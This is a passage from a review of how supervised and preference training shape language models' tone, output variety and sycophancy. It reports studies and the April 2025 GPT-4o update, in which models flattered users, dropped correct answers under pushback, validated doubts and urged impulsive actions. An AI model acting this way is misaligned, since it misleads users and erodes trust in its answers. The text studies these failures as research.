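The ordinary preference data failed to move opinions because the preferred and rejected replies took much the same positions and differed mainly in style, including length and tone. The comparisons therefore taught the model little about which views on immigration to favor and, very likely, more about manners. The study is good evidence that SFT sets a model's opinions, but it doesn't show that SFT sets a model's courtesy. It gives some reason to think that comparisons matter more for courtesy than for opinions.

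Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied politeness more directly. They used short scenes from Yoon and colleagues' 2020 experiment with human participants. In one scene, somebody has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the baker asks how it tasted. The speaker answers with one of four descriptive words or its negation. People who want to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to choose an indirect phrase such as "not amazing". A statistical model uses many such choices to estimate how much weight the speaker gives to telling the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness.

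Murthy and colleagues estimated these weights repeatedly while training two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used two sets of preference data and two algorithms, PPO and DPO, in all eight combinations. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of the preference training. A plausible reason is that the model often produces unwanted replies at first, so it is corrected often, and seldom produces them later.

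The choice of model seemed to matter more than the data or the algorithm. Qwen put more weight on telling the truth than Llama throughout, and less on appearances. Models trained on Anthropic's data, which emphasise helpfulness and harmlessness, put more weight on the listener's feelings than those trained on UltraFeedback, a synthetic set aimed at following instructions, truthfulness and honesty. Training on the same data didn't make Qwen and Llama converge. The two algorithms, PPO and DPO, gave similar results on most measures.

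Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting difference to "the choice of base model and pretraining data", but both models were already assistants that their developers had post-trained, and the researchers gave each another round of SFT before the comparisons began. The difference could come from the web text, the developers' own demonstrations and comparisons, or all of these. The experiment does show that one more round of preference training, with a single pass through the data, didn't erase what the models had learned before. But it is a narrow test of manners, because the model only chooses among eight phrases and never writes a sentence of its own.

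An older experiment suggests that neither stage automatically makes a model more polite. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained small Pythia models on Anthropic's preference data and had them complete sentences likely to draw out abuse. They scored the most toxic of five completions for each opening on a scale from 0 to 1, then averaged the scores. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored 0.51 before training, 0.54 after SFT, 0.60 after PPO and 0.50 after DPO. In OpenAI's test of InstructGPT, by contrast, the version trained with SFT alone was the least toxic. This may be partly because OpenAI's demonstrations were all meant as good replies, whereas Anthropic's data included attempts to provoke the model, but the models also differed greatly in size.

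The evidence suggests that SFT gives the assistant its basic manner and that comparisons then adjust it, by an amount that depends on how much the paired replies differ in tone. An experiment that tracked politeness in free conversation from a true base model through every training stage would settle the question, but none of these studies did this.

### Why the replies become alike

The same formula that makes a model courteous also makes it repetitive. We can measure the variety of manners in the worked example by taking the exponential of the entropy, which gives the equivalent number of equally common manners. This number falls from 2.8 in the starting model to 2.2 after training with β = 1, or 1.7 with β = 0.5.

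Training can turn a small preference among raters into a large one in the model. If the starting model gives two apologies equally often and 55 per cent of raters prefer one of them, the optimum at β = 1 reproduces the 55–45 split. At β = 0.1, a value used to train the well-known open model Zephyr, the split becomes about 88–12. If 75 per cent of raters prefer one apology, the odds at β = 0.1 are 59,049 to one, so the optimal model almost never gives the apology that the other quarter preferred. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that both RLHF and DPO exaggerate majority preferences in this way. It gives the example of two synonyms. If a person has no strong preference between them, we would want the model to keep the natural variation.

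The penalty limits the narrowing but doesn't remove its cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome so that common outcomes lose their advantage. Under the standard objective, developers have to tune β carefully. Collecting more comparisons may not prevent the narrowing either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and others in which raters favoured replies to which a base model already assigned high probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would learn this preference.

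Measurements of variety at each stage also offer evidence about which stage has the most effect. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 across 15 tasks, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. In the line trained to reason step by step, SFT removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety, DPO removed another 4 points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. In the ordinary chat line, SFT removed 38 per cent, DPO 23 points and reinforcement learning 5. The reasoning line ended with 38 per cent of the original variety and the chat line with 34 per cent.

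Both lines went through the same kinds of training, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in how their variety changed to the data. The reasoning line learned from the outputs of two other models, while the chat line drew on more sources. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the chat line began its SFT from the already narrowed reasoning model and regained some of the lost variety. Models that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or preference pairs, kept 93 per cent of their variety.

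*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also finds the biggest drop at SFT. It measures the branching factor of models writing stories, which is roughly the number of continuations that remain plausible at each step. In one set of models, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 at SFT. Further training lowered it to 2.17 with DPO or 2.19 with PPO, so the choice between them made almost no difference.

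*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for Zephyr, that DPO is the main cause of the lost variety. It sorted ten answers to each of 200 questions into clusters of similar wording. The base model's ten answers never all fell into one cluster. This happened on 1.5 per cent of questions after SFT and 4 per cent after DPO. But the average number of clusters per question fell by nearly the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and then to 8.01 after DPO. DPO stands out only if we count the questions on which all ten answers fell into one cluster.

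*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't necessarily make a model's outputs less varied. Some fine-tuned models produce more varied text than the human writing they should match. Whether a model's outputs are more or less varied than that writing depends on the model and the data.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness back further, to the base model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they planned to test. They then added one metaphor for each topic, comparing time, for example, to a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon. Asked a hundred times for a metaphor about time, the model never compared it to a sandwich, but compared it to a river 48 times. When the added metaphor was already the model's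 most common one for a topic, one example was enough for it to make up between 48 and 92 per cent of answers. An implausible metaphor for time took hold only when the researchers repeated it five to seven times. They also found that some prompts could lead base models to the same few ideas without fine-tuning.

In these results, SFT on demonstrations also works mostly by reweighting, strengthening what the base model was already inclined to write. It can introduce something new if the examples repeat it. This suggests that a few demonstrations can bring out the familiar tone of a customer-service agent, but an unusual tone would need more.

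Some of the lost variety is harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes will also give fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by looking only at correct outputs. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the narrowing remained, compared with only 38 per cent on a set of programming problems. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, even though the stories had become much more alike in content. Their vocabulary had grown more varied over the same training, so a reader who saw only one or two of the stories would be unlikely to notice the similarity.

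## What raters reward, from courtesy to flattery

An assistant's manner depends partly on what its raters liked, but most raters never wrote down their reasons. Researchers must infer them from recorded comparisons or from the scores that reward models learned to give. They have found that raters mostly like direct answers, disagree about jokes and formality, and tend to favour replies that agree with the user.

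### What the comparisons contain

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven public sets of preference data without deciding beforehand what to look for. They left out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems. For each pair of replies, they turned both texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network that must describe each difference using only about four features from a fixed set of 32. With so few, each feature tends to correspond to something a reader can recognise, such as the use of emoji.

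For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and wrote a description of it. The researchers kept only the descriptions that held up on other pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning when both replies are the same length. Some of the results concern tone.

| Preference data | What the reply does | Change in win rate (points) |
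|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Sounds optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
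| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

In PRISM and Community Alignment, people discussed questions of value with chatbots. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote for one of two chatbots' replies. The Reddit data contain votes on comments that people wrote.

Preference datasets differ in the manners they reward. Flippant jokes make a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in Anthropic's data. LMArena's voters strongly favour an informal tone, while in PRISM it counts against a reply more than any other feature compared across the datasets. Dwelling on harms and drawbacks helps on Reddit and hurts in Community Alignment. Developers often train reward models on a mixture of such datasets, so opposite preferences can cancel out and leave a feature with almost no effect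 on the score.

Raters' responses to hedging have also been mixed. InstructGPT's raters may have rewarded it, but Anthropic's crowdworkers marked uncertain replies down. Movva and colleagues point out that marking these replies down could have the unintended effect of teaching a model never to admit doubt.

The sets also differ in the replies raters chose between. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and vary in tone and in willingness to answer. A single model, prompted for diverse values, wrote Community Alignment's replies, so they differ more in subject matter than in style. Raters with strong views on good manners would have had little chance to express them there.

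The features account for about two-thirds of what a reward model can learn from the same comparisons. Where raters had explained their choices, the features matched those explanations in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. But the features are only correlated with the raters' choices and don't necessarily explain them. Community Alignment's raters marked down replies that stressed environmental sustainability by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters were politically in the centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant there. A reward model might still learn to penalise the subject where it is relevant.

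An experiment on refusals shows that such patterns affect training. On LMArena, people usually voted against replies that refused a toxic request and for replies that complied. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9 per cent on a safety test where guessing would score 25. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest cases, the score rose to 46.2 per cent, and the model did no worse on other tests.

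### Asking a reward model for one word

A reward model can score any text, including text that no rater ever saw. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten open reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

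Two models from the same developer ranked words very differently. The one built on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. It ranked slurs, swear words and words for violence last. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but it scored "homosexuals" below nearly all the code. Christian and colleagues think that names of minority groups appear so often in the rejected, unsafe examples that a reward model learns to give the names themselves low scores. If so, rewarding harmless replies could teach an assistant to avoid mentioning some of the people the training was meant to protect.

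Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones with a similar emotional charge, especially as answers to a question about the *worst* thing ever. The researchers suspect that the reward model's scores partly reflect how probable a word is under the underlying language model. Some noncommittal answers, such as "depends", scored well as both the best thing and the worst.

An obvious weakness of the method, which Movva and colleagues also raise, is that few people ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and it's unclear how far the results carry over to normal conversation. The rankings show that reward models differ a good deal in which answers they score highly. But tone takes more than one word to convey, so the rankings can't show whether a reward model would score a gentle correction above a blunt one.

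*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to studying politeness. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the internal activity of a reward model instead of to pairs of texts. The model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's 2022 data. This gave 32,000 features at each of six layers. The researchers could then delete a feature and see whether the score changed, which tests whether the feature affects the score in a way that correlations can't.

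One feature responded to "I don't know". In one example, deleting it raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features responded to thanks. The reply "France's capital is Paris" earned a higher reward when the researchers added "Thank you. No problem!", even though neither side had thanked the other. Telling the user "You're right" and admitting to an error also raised the reward considerably, both for this question and for others about *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Deleting the features for these phrases removed part of the gain, so the rest must come from something the autoencoders missed.

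This reward model gave higher scores to the outward forms of courtesy, whether or not they suited the conversation. It was a weak model, however, and the researchers looked for features in only the 2,000 comparisons with the widest score gaps, out of about 155,000. Their test replies were short and odd, and the model might do better on text that an assistant would plausibly write. It also penalised web addresses heavily. A commenter on the post counted 940 training comparisons in which only the losing reply had a link, and 199 in which only the winning reply did. This seems to conflict with Bai and colleagues' remark that crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken links, and it shows that even the collectors' impressions of their data can be unreliable.

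### When the reply agrees with the user

Rewarding a model for saying "You're right" rewards sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 apologised, thanked the user and changed its answer to India.

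Sycophancy is easy to confuse with politeness or warmth because the three often appear together. Politeness is how a reply treats the listener, warmth is how much closeness and care it expresses, and sycophancy is a fault in its content. GPT-4 could have corrected the user courteously by saying that it understood the doubt but that China still ranked first in the figures. A friendlier assistant could have added that the question comes up a lot and offered to go through the numbers. A reply of "Fine, India" would be sycophantic without being warm or especially polite.

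Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants of the time: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. There were four tasks.

- **Feedback.** The assistants commented on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. They were more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it.
- **Challenges.** After a correct answer, the user asked whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.
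- **Answers.** The user suggested an answer but said they weren't certain. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27 per cent, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.
- **Mistaken poets.** The user credited a famous poem to the wrong writer and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the error, even for poems whose authors they could name when asked.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply they preferred. But other things being equal, agreement raised a reply's chance of being preferred only a little,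 as no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness raised it too.

A small bias can matter if training amplifies it, so Sharma and colleagues also measured how sycophancy changed under optimisation. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, sycophancy increased in the feedback and mistaken-poet tasks. But when they used the same reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from a different model, sycophancy fell in the suggested-answer and mistaken-poet tasks. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. These results rule out reward as the only cause of sycophancy, though a reward model that firmly penalised it should have removed it during training.

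In another test, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won in 45 per cent of cases. Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, so vanity can't explain their choices. They also couldn't look anything up, so the agreeing replies probably persuaded them. Explaining a correction helps it win, and letting raters check the facts may help still more.

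### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users of a finished product have a more personal stake than paid raters because they judge replies about their own plans and problems. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' judgements more influence over an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was out by 30 April, when Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". In it, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), followed on 2 May. It reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

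OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it fits the Model Spec and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

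A modest change in the signals' weights can greatly change how often a model flatters. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply one point below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it two points above. (These figures are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own.) With 80 per cent of the weight on the main signal, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the model initially gave both replies equally often, then at β = 0.2 the optimal model gives the flattering reply 12 per cent of the time. Reducing the main signal's weight to 60 per cent puts the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead, and the optimal model then gives it 73 per cent of the time.

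OpenAI's standard evaluations of behaviour before the launch looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It decided to trust the users, and later called this "the wrong call".

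The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the new reward signal had trained the model to do well on much the same measures. Because the trial was short, a model that had learned to please people in the short run would do well in it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a 29 April post by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, saying that free users already had the old version back and paying users would follow. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch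 process and to let personality problems block a launch even when the user numbers look good.

This is unusually good evidence that reward can produce flattery on a large scale, because the change appeared between two versions of one product and disappeared after the rollback. It's weaker evidence that the thumbs signal in particular was the cause, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and neither account compares versions trained with and without that signal.

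### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, produced a similar problem without any ratings. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote each reply to sound warmer while keeping its content. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies. To check that the models had become warmer, they used a score that compares how likely a text is to follow "The friend said" and "The stranger said".

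The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The originals had error rates of between 4 and 35 per cent, depending on the task. (The abstract speaks of increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.)

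The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals was wider when users revealed something about themselves. It reached 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, but shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed an emotion. These failures matter because a warm assistant is supposed to help people like a sad user with a mistaken belief about medicine.

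Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest model's knowledge score dropped. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. In the most convincing check, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to sound cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also increased errors, though less consistently than fine-tuning did.

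A sentence can be both warm and accurate, as when a doctor is kind about bad news. Warmth seems to reduce accuracy because people often express it by softening or leaving out unwelcome facts, and a model that learns to write warmly learns this habit too. The cold models wrote in a direct, neutral style and lost little or no accuracy. This suggests a way to avoid the problem, because a direct reply can still be polite.

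### Learned from text or from reward?

Language models may have learned sycophancy from writing about AI. Stories, forecasts and complaints describe machines that charm or manipulate people, and a model playing the part of a chatbot may imitate them. Another explanation is that raters favour agreement, so training makes it more common. Models may also have learned sycophancy from ordinary human text, in which people defer to experts and mostly talk to others who share their views.

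The natural test is to compare a base model playing the assistant with a post-trained version of the same model. If the base model is already sycophantic, reward can't be the only cause. Ideally, the base model predates ChatGPT and the spread of chatbot text.

Researchers have run versions of this test and got contradictory results, which Yao, Parihar and colleagues review in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's largest PaLM base models, and more of it after instruction tuning. But the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. In 2026, Genadi and colleagues reported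 that small base models give up about half their answers when challenged, while Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models "barely cave".

Yao and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from counting changed answers. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 80 per cent and answer B 10 per cent. A's lead, measured as the log of their ratio, is ln 8, or about 2.1. Someone then says "I think the answer is B", and the probabilities become 50 and 30 per cent. The claim has cut the lead by 1.6, to 0.5, but the answer is still A. A less certain model that started at 50 and 20 per cent, a lead of 0.9, would have switched to B after the same push. Counting changed answers makes the first model look more independent, when it was only more certain to begin with.

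They measured the push and the lead separately in 13 versions of open models from five families, including the base models and, in two families, the versions saved after SFT and after preference training. All the base models already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claims than to those of someone who is usually wrong. Post-training changed the size of these effects but not their order. But when a user objected during a conversation without offering a reason or another answer, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model. If the user also named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned answers they had been sure of nearly as readily as answers they had barely preferred. A model weighing evidence would have kept more of the answers it was sure of.

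The two sides of the dispute may have been measuring different things. Deference to a claim comes from pretraining, and it doesn't seem to require stories about AI. It appears when the model completes a plain multiple-choice question with no assistant involved, and human writing is full of reasons to trust professors. Isolating the effect of text about AI would require training two otherwise identical base models, one with that text and one without it, and none of these studies did that.

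Giving in to an objection comes from post-training, but reward isn't always the cause. The versions trained with SFT alone also gave in, and the warmth experiments produced sycophancy from demonstrations alone. However, demonstrations may carry the effects of earlier rewards, because people don't always write them. OpenAI describes its own as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models", and an existing model has usually been trained to win approval.

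The models in Yao's study have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are around two years old, so we can't infer from the results how often the large commercial assistants of late 2026 give way. Even a current figure would need careful interpretation. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) counts five main ways of measuring sycophancy and notes that researchers haven't checked whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text could distinguish them 57.8 per cent of the time, but the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from its fourteenth layer onwards. Training a model to stand its ground after "Are you sure?" may therefore leave it just as ready to praise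 a bad poem.

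## How tuned models differ from base models in tone

A base model and its tuned version share an architecture and almost all of their training text, so comparing them is the most direct way to measure what post-training does to tone. Researchers can make this comparison only when a developer publishes both versions, as Meta has with Llama. For most commercial assistants, they have to compare the tuned model with people or with another company's model, so the result also reflects differences in web text, size and system prompts.

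### Style and formatting

Milička and colleagues compared each model's continuation of a 500-word opening with what the human author had written next. They scored both texts on six dimensions of style, such as how conversational or informational a text is. The second part of a human-written English text was on average 1.5 points more informational than the first, so they measured each model's shift against the normal variation between two parts of a human text.

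The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to the human authors. On average, its style differed from theirs about as much as two parts of the same human text differ from each other. The tuned version failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of those were all written in much the same highly informational and overtly persuasive style. The older base model davinci-002 did well on a dimension where most other models failed: how much a text relies on the situation to make its meaning clear. The other models tended to spell out what they were referring to, where a person might just write "there" or "later".

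Post-training may not explain all of this, because only the tuned models received an instruction about style. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own under the short instruction. Some of what readers recognise as a chatbot's style may therefore come from the operator's instructions. The temperature setting had no systematic effect.

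Tuning can also make a model more like people. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) tested three versions of GPT-3 on subject-verb agreement, the acceptability of sentences and knowledge of everyday events. The version trained with RLHF gave the most human-like answers and made mistakes similar to those people make. This is compatible with the results on style, because answering questions about sentences is a different skill from writing several pages in somebody else's voice.

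Some changes in vocabulary probably come from raters. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of a Llama model. Of 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused by language models, the tuned version used 28 more often than the base version did. In an experiment, human evaluators also favoured text containing words of this kind. The study leaves open whether this preference reflects who the evaluators were or something about the task of rating.

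Preference training can change the layout of a reply while leaving its tone much the same. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert prints answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" from two versions of Tülu 3 70B, an open model built on Llama 3.1. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. After further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), its answer was nearly twice as long, with numbered lists, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. The two answers contain similar information, and both have the impersonal tone of a textbook.

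The reply grew longer even though the developers used a form of DPO designed to control length. Lambert explains that many users who judge quickly find a longer answer more thorough or trustworthy, and that training optimizes for the average preference of many raters. We can't tell from one chosen example how often this happens, but longer replies became so common that AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking of chat models, now corrects for length.

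Developers may also push the same habit in opposite directions. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by language models, along with markdown, the plain-text marks that chat windows display as headings, lists and bold type. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the tuned version used none. Markdown features also fell, from 28 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, by contrast, used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words in ordinary essays and 14.03 in a separate test of 5,000-word essays. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

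The Llama comparison is based on only four em dashes, all in the base model's 8,186 words. If both versions had used them at the same rate, all four would have appeared in the base model's text about 5 per cent of the time, and more often if dashes cluster in particular essays. The tuned version's lack of em dashes is more convincing, because two tuned Llama models also produced none in roughly 40,000 words of other essays. The evidence that OpenAI's training raised the rate is weaker, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.1's base model and Freeburg has to infer the increase from the Llama base model's low rate.

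The rate also varies between models from one developer. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 used only 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words. Models also differ in how easily an instruction changes the habit. When told to write plain prose without markdown, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 9.09 em dashes per 1,000 words to 0.19, while GPT-4.1 fell only to 9.10. When a further test explicitly banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86. Post-training can evidently leave a habit that is hard to remove with instructions, even one unrelated to courtesy or safety.

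### Politeness strategies

Courtesy is harder to measure than punctuation. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on OpenAI's toxicity test only when told to be respectful, but that test measured abuse and didn't examine how a model delivers bad news. Zhao and Hawkins (2025) examined this in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, using the scenes from Yoon and colleagues' experiment, in which a speaker judges somebody's cake or performance and wants to be informative, kind or both. In the first of Zhao and Hawkins's two experiments, models chose among the same eight phrases as the human participants.

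The eleven models included four pairs of base and tuned versions. Rank correlation measures how well each model's choices matched the order of people's preferences, where 1 is a perfect match. Average squared error measures how far the model's probabilities were from the human ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Correlation, base | Correlation, tuned | Error, base | Error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
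| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.028 | 0.033 |

Tuning improved the correlation in every pair, though hardly at all for Qwen. It also increased the error in three pairs. One likely reason for the increase is that the models tended to choose the same phrase every time, which preference training encourages, while people spread their choices over several phrases. Size made a much bigger difference than tuning. The correlation for the base version of Llama rose from 0.11 at 8 billion parameters to 0.66 at 70 billion, so large base models already reflect a good deal of how people soften criticism.

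Zhao and Hawkins also tested the models without giving them a goal, to see what they did by default. In three of the four pairs, tuning moved the default choices away from the ones the models made when told to make the listener feel good, the opposite of what we would expect if tuning simply made models kinder. GPT-4o's default choices were almost identical to the ones it made when told to be informative, with a correlation of 0.99. But even when told to be informative, models sometimes softened their verdict on a poor performance where people would say "was bad".

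In the second experiment, 156 people and three tuned models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own comments for the same scenes. The researchers classified the politeness strategies in each comment using Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 scheme. Positive politeness builds rapport, with a compliment, for instance, or an encouraging remark about next time. Negative politeness avoids imposing on the listener, and includes hedges and apologies.

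Both people and models used more positive politeness when the performance was better. People also hedged less when they had something good to say, but the models kept hedging. This can mislead users. If an assistant writes "your analysis seems reasonably sound", the user can't tell whether it has found a weakness or is expressing approval.

A separate group of 156 people nevertheless preferred the models' comments to the human ones in 66 per cent of trials. The preference was strongest when the speaker wanted to be informative (about 72 per cent) and weakest when the speaker had no stated goal (about 58 per cent). Preferred and rejected comments used nearly the same mix of politeness strategies, so the mix doesn't explain the choice. Zhao and Hawkins guess that evaluators sometimes ignored the goal and picked whichever comment sounded nicer. If InstructGPT's raters did the same, they would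 have rewarded pleasant wording without meaning to.

The evaluators were also onlookers, and a baker may find a heavily hedged verdict on the cake more irritating than an onlooker does. The second experiment included no base models, so it can't establish that post-training caused the extra hedging. The researchers suspect it did, because developers train models to avoid harm. OpenAI's early instruction to reward epistemic humility would have had a similar effect.

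### What a personality questionnaire measures

Other researchers give models personality tests designed for people. One of the most common is the Big Five Inventory, which uses 44 statements to measure openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) lists the statements as researchers present them to models. Each begins "I see myself as someone who" and ends with a phrase such as "tends to find fault with others", "is helpful and unselfish with others" or "is relaxed, handles stress well". The model rates its agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

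Psychologists worry that people will give answers that obviously make a good impression, a tendency they call social desirability. A language model has an additional reason to give such answers, because post-training has taught it to write as a helpful and courteous assistant, and such an assistant would presumably agree that it is helpful. Its answer shows that it has learned the assistant's manner, but may not show what it does when a user is rude or a task goes wrong.

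*The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) describes a version of the test in which the model responds to short scenes in prose rather than with a number. In one scene, a housemate has painted the model's bedroom without asking because she had paint left over, and the model has to say how it would feel and what it would do. Researchers can examine the answers for tone, but they are still self-descriptions, and the situations are imaginary.

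*The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested whether such answers predict behaviour. It gave six base models and their tuned versions the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-control. Each model answered every item 27 times, under three system prompts and three temperatures, so that one odd answer wouldn't decide the result. The study found that a model's self-reports didn't reliably predict its behaviour.

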